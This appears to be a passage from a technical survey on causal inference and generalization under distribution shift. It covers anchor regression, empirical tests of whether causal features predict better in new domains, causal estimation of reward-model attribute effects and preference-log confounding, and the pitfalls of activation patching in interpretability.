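Invariant methods are designed for arbitrarily strong shifts, which are rare in practice, while ordinary regression assumes no shift at all. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) describes the ordinary and causal predictors as the ends of a spectrum, and suggests that models in between may do well when the new setting is only moderately different.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Anchor regression*, chooses a point on this spectrum. It uses an anchor A, a variable from outside the system that records where differences in the data come from, such as which hospital a patient was in. It splits each prediction error into the part that a regression on A explains and the remainder, then minimizes

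mean of (remainder)² + γ × mean of (part explained by A)².

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

Suppose half of the patients are in a hospital where thermometers read 0.5 too high and half are in one where they read 0.5 too low. Everything else is the same as in the original thermometer example. The table shows each predictor's error in new hospitals where the thermometers are off by different amounts.

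| γ | Predictor | Off by 0.5 | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33X₁ + 0.67X₂ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 11.33 |
| 4 | 0.56X₁ + 0.44X₂ | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 5.30 |
| 16 | 0.81X₁ + 0.19X₂ | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.57 |
| No limit | X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, each γ gives the smallest worst-case error for shifts up to a certain size. In the example that size is 0.5 × √γ, so γ = 4 is best if thermometers could be off by up to 1. As γ grows, the predictor approaches the causal one here, as it does whenever A is a valid instrument. If A affects Y directly or through a hidden cause, the method can't recover the causal effects, but its guarantee on prediction error still holds.

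The training data do not determine γ, so the analyst has to choose it by judging how large future shifts could be. The method protects only against the kinds of shift that the anchor caused in the training data. If the two hospitals had differed only in how serious their patients' infections were, the thermometer would keep a weight of 0.8 for any positive γ.

### Using data from the new setting

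A hospital can often predict better by looking at its own patients before using the model. In the exercise example, the slope equals 2 − 1/Var(X). An analyst with data from enough towns could discover this pattern and calculate the right slope for a new town from its residents' exercise alone. Reddy and colleagues argue that when hidden causes shift, models need to learn such setting-specific relationships as well as invariant ones. They recommend giving the model proxies for the hidden cause and summary statistics for each setting, such as the mean and spread of X.

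Unlabelled data can help even if Y's own mechanism changes. Suppose a new hospital does not know how common the infection is but finds that 26% of its tests are positive. If π is the unknown share of infected patients and the test works as before, then

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26,

so π is 20%, and 69% of patients with a positive test are infected. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend this reasoning to outcomes that depend on other features, by solving a similar equation for each kind of patient. The method requires some effect of Y, like the test result, that still depends on Y in the same way as before.

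If the new hospital can also record a few outcomes, it can compare candidate models directly. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the number of cases needed to reliably pick the better of two models is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in their errors. In the thermometer example, a modest sample would reveal a stuck thermometer. Distinguishing models with nearly equal errors takes many more cases, but choosing the worse one then adds little error.

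### What an agent robust to every shift must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether a system could handle all such shifts without causal knowledge. They consider an agent that makes one decision based on what it observes. Its score depends on the decision and on other variables, some of which the agent may not observe. They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every shift in a large class, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its score.

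The class consists of local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether a simulated patient has a fever, and scores a point for a correct guess. With probability p the simulation gives the patient an infection, and otherwise it sets the patient's temperature to normal. The agent knows p but sees nothing else. If 80% of infected patients get a fever, the chance of a fever is 0.8p, so the best guess switches from "no fever" to "fever" at p = 0.625. An observer who sees only the guesses can find this point and calculate the fever rate among infected patients as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Similar tests with the infection removed give the fever rate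 without it, and comparing the two rates gives the effect of the infection.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its score. This covers prediction and diagnosis, but not a robot that moves objects around.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of those variables. Otherwise one fixed decision could be right everywhere.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Coping with unknown shifts is at least as hard, so the conclusion applies to agents that can do that too.
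- The probabilities are not finely tuned. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome might never affect the best decision, so the agent's choices would reveal nothing about it.

Richens and Everitt expected they could drop the first condition. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on the case without it, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

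An observer can recover an approximate causal model even if the agent is not optimal, as long as the agent's average score is always within a small amount δ of the best possible. The model's errors are roughly proportional to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these shifts.

Handling every local shift in every relevant variable is a very demanding requirement. A model that copes only with somewhat worse thermometers does not meet it, and Richens and Everitt expect such a model to contain only partial causal knowledge. An agent that meets the requirement has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one. The theorem does not imply that anyone would find a graph inside the program.

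The theorem also implies that a training method can produce an agent robust to all these shifts only if its training data determine the causal graph. The hospital's original records are consistent with X being either a test that infection turns positive or a contact that causes infection. Without further assumptions, no method trained on those records alone can guarantee the right prediction in both cases when X becomes more common.

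## Do causal features predict better in new settings? The experiments

Causal features give the smallest worst-case error when the outcome's mechanism stays the same and the features can shift by any amount. But real shifts are limited, and real datasets often lack some of the causes. Researchers have therefore tested whether models that use only causal features do better in a new state, hospital or group of people, and in most of these tests these models did worse.

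### Sixteen tasks with records about people

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared sets of features on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The features have plain meanings, such as age or schooling, so the researchers could consult published studies and a doctor about which ones cause the outcome. They sorted features by these rules:

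- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
- The arguably causal features include all of the causal ones. They also include features that affect the outcome but may be affected by it in turn, and features that plausibly affect it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

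In the diabetes task, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
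| Which intensive-care patients die in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None chosen |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models and tested each on data from its training domain and data from a new one. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are people of different races. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both domains, up to the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features also did at least as well in every task as those that used the smaller causal set.

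Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In 7 of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between the old domain and the new one when models used all features. The drop was smaller with causal features only for predicting deaths in intensive care, where the models with five features predicted the most common outcome for every patient, so their accuracy was stable but their predictions were useless.

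In the five tasks with anti-causal features, models using only those features did no better than a constant guess in the old domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Algorithms designed to find invariant relationships did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to try them, neither invariant risk minimization nor any of four similar methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. Another algorithm, which learns causal graphs from data, classified the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

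The results for these algorithms agree with an earlier study of images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) tested algorithms designed for new domains on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully tuned, was as good as the best of them. They also argued that such an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, which matters for some of the newer results below.

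Nastl and Hardt probably put some features in the wrong group, so they checked whether this could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added others, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Smaller sets did better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those sets all left out the skill the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

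This is strong evidence about what to do with data of this kind, but a weaker test of the theory. The theory requires all the direct causes, and five measurements can't include every cause of death in intensive care. The arguably causal sets come closer to including them all. In 15 of the 16 tasks, their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop with all features, so leaving out the remaining features didn't measurably improve stability. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in such data. They think advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets where the methods succeed.

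They also suggest a simple explanation. If domains differ only by covariate shift, a model that predicts well for every combination of features in one domain will also predict well in the others, whether or not its features are causes.

### Extra features as stand-ins for a hidden cause

Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of using all features to shifts in hidden confounders, for which non-causal features can serve as proxies. This explanation also applies when the relationship between features and outcome changes.

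In the earlier example of exercise and fitness, general health, which nobody records, affects both how much people exercise (X) and their fitness score. Health varies four times as much in the second town as in the first. Suppose a survey also asks people to rate their own health. The rating (W) equals true health plus an error with a variance of 0.25 and has no effect on fitness.

| Predictor fitted in the first town | Squared error, first town | Squared error, second town |
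|---|---|---|
| X, the true effect of exercise | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5X, the best predictor from exercise alone | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1.17X + 0.67W, the best predictor from both | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Adding the rating makes the predictor more accurate in both towns and reduces the accuracy it loses when moved between them. This benefit depends on people in both towns rating themselves in the same way. If people in the second town gave ratings 2 points higher for the same health, the last predictor's error there would be about 2.03, and exercise alone would predict better.

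In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with X in every environment, but a hidden confounder differs so much between environments that ordinary regression fits a downward trend. Invariant risk minimization and two related methods do the same. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment corrects the direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improves predictions in new environments.

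Reddy and colleagues also report that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks, and that models that learn more about environment-specific relationships tend to be more accurate in both old and new settings. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that hidden confounders produced the result in each of the 16 tasks, because extra features can also help just by carrying more information about the outcome. Under either explanation, it makes sense to keep informative features unless there is a reason to expect their relationship with the outcome to change.

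### Tests that reward shortcuts

Other researchers question the tests themselves. When they plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on data from a new setting, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Many people took this to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a model that relied on one should do well on familiar data and badly on new data.

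Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern arises because popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would make models relying on shortcuts less accurate. If most cows in the new photographs still stand on grass, a model that identifies cows by the grass will keep scoring well. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited show the pattern.

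A 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition of this kind in words. The correlation between the shortcut and the outcome must reverse in the new setting or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the thermometer example, the causal predictor did better only once the variance of the thermometers' error had risen more than sixfold. The thermometer model would therefore do better on a benchmark with a fourfold rise, but it would be the wrong choice for a hospital that expects a tenfold rise.

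This argument would become circular if researchers counted a benchmark as valid only when ordinary training failed on it, because causal methods could then never lose. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues partly avoid this by stating their conditions in terms of the shift. They also recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that changed a relationship for reasons unconnected with any model. But if few natural shifts meet their conditions, ordinary training is a sensible default for most moves to a new setting, as Nastl and Hardt conclude. Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give rare shifts that do a lot of damage.

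### Failures that averages hide

A shortcut can also do harm that a benchmark's average doesn't show. Suppose a new wildlife camera takes 800 photographs in daylight and 200 in infrared at night. One model relies on colour and is right 95% of the time in daylight but only 50% in infrared. Another relies on shape and is right 80% of the time in both. The first model has the higher average, 86% against 80%, although it is far worse in infrared.

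Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups without defining them in advance. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which examples from the new setting each model got right. They then used an optimization procedure to search for a set of examples on which the models that were better on familiar data did worse. They measured the final correlations on models not used in the search.

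The table shows the largest sets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Examples from the new setting | Largest such set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one hospital, tumour or normal | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
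| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images and −0.60 on the set of 55,000. Picking a model by its accuracy on familiar X-rays would have tended to give a worse one for most of the new patients. In the sketches, by contrast, the problem affected only a small group.

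A search this flexible might find a bad set in any data, so its results need to be compared with other sets. Random sets of the same size still had a strong positive correlation. Sets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, which suggests that the search was not just collecting difficult cases. The result also held, though more weakly, when the models used for testing had entirely different designs from those used in the search.

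Wrong labels remain a possible alternative explanation. If a radiologist's report has led to the wrong label, a better model will disagree with that label more often and appear to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues rule out uniform labelling errors with the comparison to the most misclassified examples, but this comparison may not rule out errors concentrated in certain kinds of patient. An independent reading of a sample of the X-rays would help settle this.

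Even when a shortcut causes the errors, developers may not be able to identify it. The camera-trap set contains more infrared photographs and partly hidden animals, and the X-ray set differs from the rest in patients' sex, race and rates of certain lung conditions. There is no comparable description of the tissue slides. Developers can't drop a feature that nobody can identify, but they can still report accuracy on the affected examples.

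The study shows that average performance in a new setting can be higher even when predictions are worse for a large share of the people there. It covers only images and online comments, so it isn't evidence that the 16 tabular tasks contain similar groups.

### When a few outcomes from the new setting are enough

Causal knowledge can also help by shortening the list of models worth trying. Kostin and colleagues study a hospital-like situation in which there are many old records, a few labelled cases from the new setting, and a list of candidate feature sets. Each set gives one linear model trained on the old records. Write R(I) for the squared error in the new setting of the model that uses feature set I, and I* for the best set on the list. The labelled cases are enough to match the best model if, for every other set I,

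R(I) − R(I*) ≥ C × log(number of candidate sets) / n,

where n is the number of labelled cases and C is a constant. In words, the best candidate has to beat the others by a clear margin, and the margin it needs shrinks as labels accumulate.

The result also requires plentiful old records, a best candidate close to the best possible linear model for the new setting, a shift in the features that is not too extreme, and a minimum number of labelled cases, which grows with the number of features. When the condition fails, the procedure is still about as good as training on the new cases alone. For two candidates, the paper proves that no algorithm can reliably do better than this condition allows, apart from the constant.

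Causal knowledge can reduce the number of candidate feature sets. Nine features give 512 possible sets, and log 512 is nine times log 2, so narrowing the list to two can cut the number of labels needed for a given margin by a factor of up to nine, once the minimum is met.

The worked example has two causes of the outcome, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄. In the new setting, every feature except X₄ shifts by t standard deviations of the noise.

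| Features | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ only | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Using all four features is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats using only the causes until about 2.4. After that the gap grows with t², so causal knowledge matters when shifts are large, which is also when a few labels can reveal them. The last row shows how an automatic method can fail. If the old settings differed only in X₁, invariant causal prediction would return X₁ alone, and a model using only that true cause would do worst of all.

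Kostin and colleagues also ran the procedure on two real systems, and report that the experiments support the theory. The first is a tunnel with a lamp, polarizing filters and light sensors, whose causal graph physicists know. There, they used an invariance test on three old settings to list the candidate feature sets. The second consists of gene activity measurements from human cells. Hidden confounding was so strong in that system that no feature set passed the invariance test, so the researchers had to keep all 512 sets as candidates and choose among them using only the labelled cases.

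### The cost of assuming the wrong structure

Some 2026 results are more favourable to causal methods. A method that enforces the wrong kind of invariance can discard useful information, as with the film and product reviews earlier. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to avoid this by using the data to choose among three causal structures. Each structure implies a different independence between the learned features, the outcome and the environment. The method measures how badly the current features violate each independence and gives most weight to the one that is easiest to satisfy while still predicting well.

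The experiment uses coloured digits, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matches the correct label for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test. A model that used only colour would therefore be 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

| Method | Causal structure assumed | Test accuracy (± variation between runs) |
|---|---|---|
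| Ordinary training | None | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | Wrong one | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE, another invariance method | Right one | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| Behnam and Wang's method | Chosen from the data | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

Behnam and Wang attribute the low accuracy in the second row to assuming the wrong structure, but the table is weak evidence for that. The 6-point gap between the first two rows is small compared with the variation over five runs, and the method that assumed the right structure did worst. Their own method was clearly better than the others, but its 45% accuracy is still below the 50% that guessing would give, so it still relied on colour. They also chose the penalty strength using accuracy in the test environment, which a developer preparing for an unknown setting can't do.

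Their other results are more encouraging. On data simulated from published causal graphs, the method picked the right structure in 75% to 95% of runs. On three image benchmarks, it beat the best of the other methods by 2.1 to 4.2 points on average, again with the penalty tuned on the test domain. In these image experiments, they trained only a small network added to a fixed, pretrained one. When they trained the whole network on one of the benchmarks, with photographs as the new domain, the method lost its advantage, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for ordinary training.

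### Choosing features for a new setting

Suppose the first hospital treats everyone and wants to share its model for predicting deaths with a second hospital. The model's inputs don't include severity, but they do include whether a doctor ordered a kidney test. The first hospital's doctors order the test for 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. Of the patients with a test, 35% die, compared with 7.4% of the rest. Ordering the test doesn't affect survival, so it is a shortcut, but it does help the model predict deaths.

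The analyst should first ask the second hospital what it does differently, and by how much. The table assumes that the second hospital has the same mix of patients and death rates as the first. It compares the model with one that predicts the average risk of 19% for everyone.

| Who gets the test at the second hospital | Squared error with the test feature | Squared error without it |
|---|---|---|
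| 90% of severe, 10% of mild (as before) | 0.135 | 0.154 |
| 90% of severe, 20% of mild | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| 90% of severe, 50% of mild | 0.157 | 0.154 |
| Everyone | 0.180 | 0.154 |

The feature is worth keeping if the second hospital tests twice as many mild patients, but not if it tests everyone, so knowing that the feature isn't a cause is not enough to decide whether to keep it.

The analyst should then train a baseline model on all the features that will be available at the second hospital. Given the results on the 16 tabular tasks, anyone who proposes a smaller set of features should show that it does better under a shift the hospital expects. Features that will be missing, or that staff will record differently, are good candidates for removal.

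The next step is to measure accuracy separately for groups such as men and women, wards, age bands and patients with particular diseases. Comparing several models within each group helps. If the models that are more accurate overall are less accurate than the others in one group, they may be relying on a shortcut that fails there, or the labels for that group may be poor.

The analyst can test for the suspected shortcut directly by taking records held back from training, marking every patient as tested and running the model again. The model then predicts 350 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 190, although the number who actually died is unchanged. Real records from a period when doctors tested everyone would provide a better test, because other things may change along with the testing policy.

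Finally, the second hospital should record some outcomes of its own before relying on the model. If it tests everyone, 100 patients would be enough to pick the better of the two models about 97% of the time. The analyst should also compare the predicted number of deaths with the actual number. If both models are far off, the risks themselves have probably changed, and the hospital needs to retrain on its own patients instead of searching for a better set of features.

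## Checking the assumptions when the system under study is a trained model

A researcher who studies a trained neural network can run it twice on the same input and change one thing the second time. If the network's weights stay fixed and its output involves no randomness, the researcher sees both potential outcomes, whereas a hospital sees a patient's outcome either with the drug or without it. Ignorability holds by design, because the researcher decides which runs to change.

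The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. A change to a text or to a network's internal state is often difficult to define, and it can create a combination that never occurs in normal use. Ignorability is again in doubt when developers learn from logs of what people happened to ask and choose.

### The effect of a text's tone or length

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether politer appointment letters make more patients turn up. It has several hundred letters, some polite and some blunt, and sends each patient one at random. This makes the patients who get polite letters comparable to those who get blunt ones, but the letters may still differ in other ways. Suppose 80% of the polite letters and 30% of the blunt ones include directions to the clinic. If directions raise attendance by 6 percentage points and politeness raises it by 4, attendance will be 4 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 6 = 7 points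 higher with the polite letters.

Features like politeness are latent treatments, because the hospital assigns whole letters and the features come with them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, cite Fong and Grimmer for the claim that failing to measure every feature that affects the outcome necessarily biases the result. That is slightly too strong for a simple difference in averages. If directions were equally common in polite and blunt letters, the hospital would correctly find 4 points. It could arrange this by writing each letter in four versions, polite and blunt, with and without directions. It could only do so for features that someone thought of.

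The same problem arises with reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model, so they want to know what the scores depend on. If long answers score higher, length itself may raise the score, or long answers may be more complete. Developers can score any number of texts, but they lack the right text to compare with. For example, they don't have a blunt version of a given polite answer that is identical in every other way.

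Researchers can estimate how an attribute of an answer affects a reward model's score by asking a language model to rewrite the answer with only that attribute changed. But the language model will often change other things too, such as fixing typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. If the answer has the attribute, the language model removes it and then puts it back. If the answer lacks the attribute, the language model adds it and then removes it. The method then compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original.

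One example is a film review that begins with "It" and is full of typos. The attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score.

| Text | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. As more typos were added to the reviews that started with a vowel, the estimates from single rewrites became increasingly wrong, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero.

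Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the accidental changes follow the same pattern in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute. The first assumption fails if, say, the language model adds detail whenever it makes a review more positive and removes it whenever it makes a review more negative. If a positive tone adds 1 point to the score, the extra detail half a point and the corrected typos 2 points, rewriting a negative review once gives an estimated effect of 3.5 points. Rewriting it twice gives 1.5, because this removes the error from the typos but not the error from the added detail.

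On several leading reward models, double rewriting estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. One model they tested was designed to correct several supposed biases of another, including a preference for length, but it improved on length less than it had seemed to.

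Consistency remains a matter of judgement. A rewrite meant to make an answer "more helpful" could add facts, clarify the wording or make the tone friendlier, and these are different versions of the treatment. Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewrites and revise their instructions until the intended attribute changes, but they acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite. The effect can also depend on the starting point, since making helpful answers unhelpful may change the score by a different amount than making unhelpful answers helpful.

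In experiments on human readers, each version of a letter also needs its own randomly chosen readers, because someone who has read the polite version can't read the blunt one as if for the first time.

### Learning preferences from logged choices

Developers usually train reward models on records of human choices, in which a person enters a prompt, sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard model gives each answer a score r and assumes that, for prompt x,

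P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time. The choices identify only differences in score between answers to the same prompt, because adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change anyone's choice.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the pair of answers as the treatment and the choice as the outcome. Let L(x; a, b) be 1 if a person would choose a when shown x, a and b, and 0 otherwise. Their assumptions are as follows:

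- Consistency: the recorded choice is L(x; a, b) for the prompt and answers that the person actually saw.
- Ignorability: the choices a person would make are independent of which prompt and answers that person sees.
- Overlap: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Together these assumptions imply that the share of people who chose *a* among those who saw the combination equals the share of all raters who would choose *a* if shown the combination. The list omits the no-interference assumption, which fails if a very good answer early in a session makes a rater harsher for the next hour.

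Consistency can fail if people favour whichever answer is on the left, because the comparison "a against b" then has two versions, one for each order. Randomizing the order makes the result an average over both.

Ignorability is the main problem, because people usually write the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like technical answers. Suppose half of all users are experts, and that 80% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a technical answer, whatever the topic. If prompts were assigned to users at random, 55% would choose the technical answer for either kind of topic. But if experts write 90% of the niche prompts and 10% of the everyday ones, users in the logs would choose it for 75% of niche prompts and 35% of everyday ones. A reward model trained on these logs would learn that the topic changes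 what people want, although the difference comes only from who wrote the prompts.

One experiment tested this kind of confounding on a dataset with two groups of raters. One group asked for help and judged which answer was more helpful, while the other tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was more harmless. Other researchers had added artificial labels for how each group would have judged answers to the other's prompts. When the training data included each group's judgments only on its own kind of prompt, all three reward models in the experiment predicted its judgments on the other kind correctly less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

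Mixing the prompts between the groups during training improved all the models. Giving each goal its own final scoring step also helped, as did penalizing the model for keeping information about which group a rater belonged to. Neither model change would be enough for ordinary logs, because the experiment gave the models each rater's goal, which real logs rarely record.

Overlap cannot hold literally, since most prompts and answers appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker requirements. A limited set of features, such as truthfulness and tone, must capture everything about the texts that affects the scores, and every combination of these features must be possible. The second requirement fails if, for example, complete answers are never short.

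Another experiment used answers already rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. The "true" score was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters following instructions. Reward models were trained on data in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. Each model was then tested on new answers with the same correlation and on answers where the correlation was negative.

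| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The first column of results hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on similar data would miss most of the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to that in the third row. More data would help in principle, because unusual combinations do occur, though rarely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such combinations deliberately. They consider random assignment of prompts and answers across a representative group of people the gold standard.

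### Replacing a network's activations

Researchers also use interventions to find out how a network produces its answers. As a network processes an input, its units compute numbers called activations, layer by layer. In activation patching, a researcher replaces some activations with those from another run and observes how the output changes.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones digits, determining whether to carry a one, and then adding the tens.

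1. Run the model on 18 + 11, which needs no carry, and save its activations at some layer.
2. Run it on 27 + 64, which needs a carry and gives 91.
3. During the second run, replace the part of the layer that supposedly holds the carry with the saved values, and let the run continue.
4. Check whether the answer is now 81, which is what the schoolbook method gives for 27 + 64 if one forgets to carry.

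Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If they match for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

Networks rarely store a piece of information in a single unit, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. Distributed alignment search keeps the network fixed and adjusts a direction until replacing the values along it produces the predicted outputs. Because the search optimizes for those outputs, it can also find directions that produce them for the wrong reason.

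### Activations the network never produces

For activation patching, the counterpart of overlap is that the network sometimes produces activations like the patched-in ones on its own. A researcher can set a network's activations to any values and observe the effect, but if the network never produces similar activations itself, the effect may not show how it normally works.

Even values taken from real runs can form an unnatural combination. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted as a point, always lie within distance 1 of the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Combining the first value from one run with the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that something like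 this eventually happens for almost any shape of the natural range. They also found activations outside the natural distribution when they applied three popular methods to real networks.

A small artificial network in their paper shows how this can mislead. It answers "A" if any of three units in its second layer is active. The third unit adds the first two activations from the layer below, subtracts the other two, and is active only if the result is positive.

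| Input | Activations in the layer below | Result for the third unit |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Second kind of A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| First kind of B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Second kind of B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |
| First kind of B, after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The intervention uses a common technique, adding the average difference between A and B. The network then answers "A" as expected, but only because of the third unit, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced how the network usually recognizes A.

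Moving activations outside their natural range is sometimes harmless. For example, moving them along a direction that the later layers don't use can't affect the output. But Grant and colleagues also show that a replacement can appear harmless in one context and change the output in another. They advise testing it in several contexts and reporting how far the activations moved from their natural range.

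They reduced the problem by penalizing unnatural activations while searching for a direction. In a simulated task, this cut a measure of the distance between natural and replaced activations from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. They warn that smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

Software can automate part of this check. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, measures the Mahalanobis distance of replaced activations from the average, which accounts for how much activations normally vary and how they vary together. By default, it flags distances above 2. Researchers should first see how often ordinary activations exceed that limit, because in a normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, a typical point is about 32 from the average.

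### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even when every replacement stays within the natural range, more than one explanation can fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

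A search for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, found 85 perfect ones. On average, each had about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates. A second search, which started from two algorithms for XOR and tested which places in the network matched them under interventions, found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

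As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanations did not narrow them to one either. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from large language models, which nobody can search exhaustively. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. If two of them predict different outputs for a new intervention, a researcher can carry out the intervention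 and reject at least one.

The circuit researchers find can also depend on how they look for it. Suppose an output needs two components. Breaking either one stops the output, so a researcher who damages a working run one component at a time finds both. A researcher who repairs a broken run one component at a time finds neither, because repairing only one has no effect. If either component is enough on its own, the repair method finds both and the damage method finds neither. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews this and other reasons why a circuit may not identify a unique mechanism.

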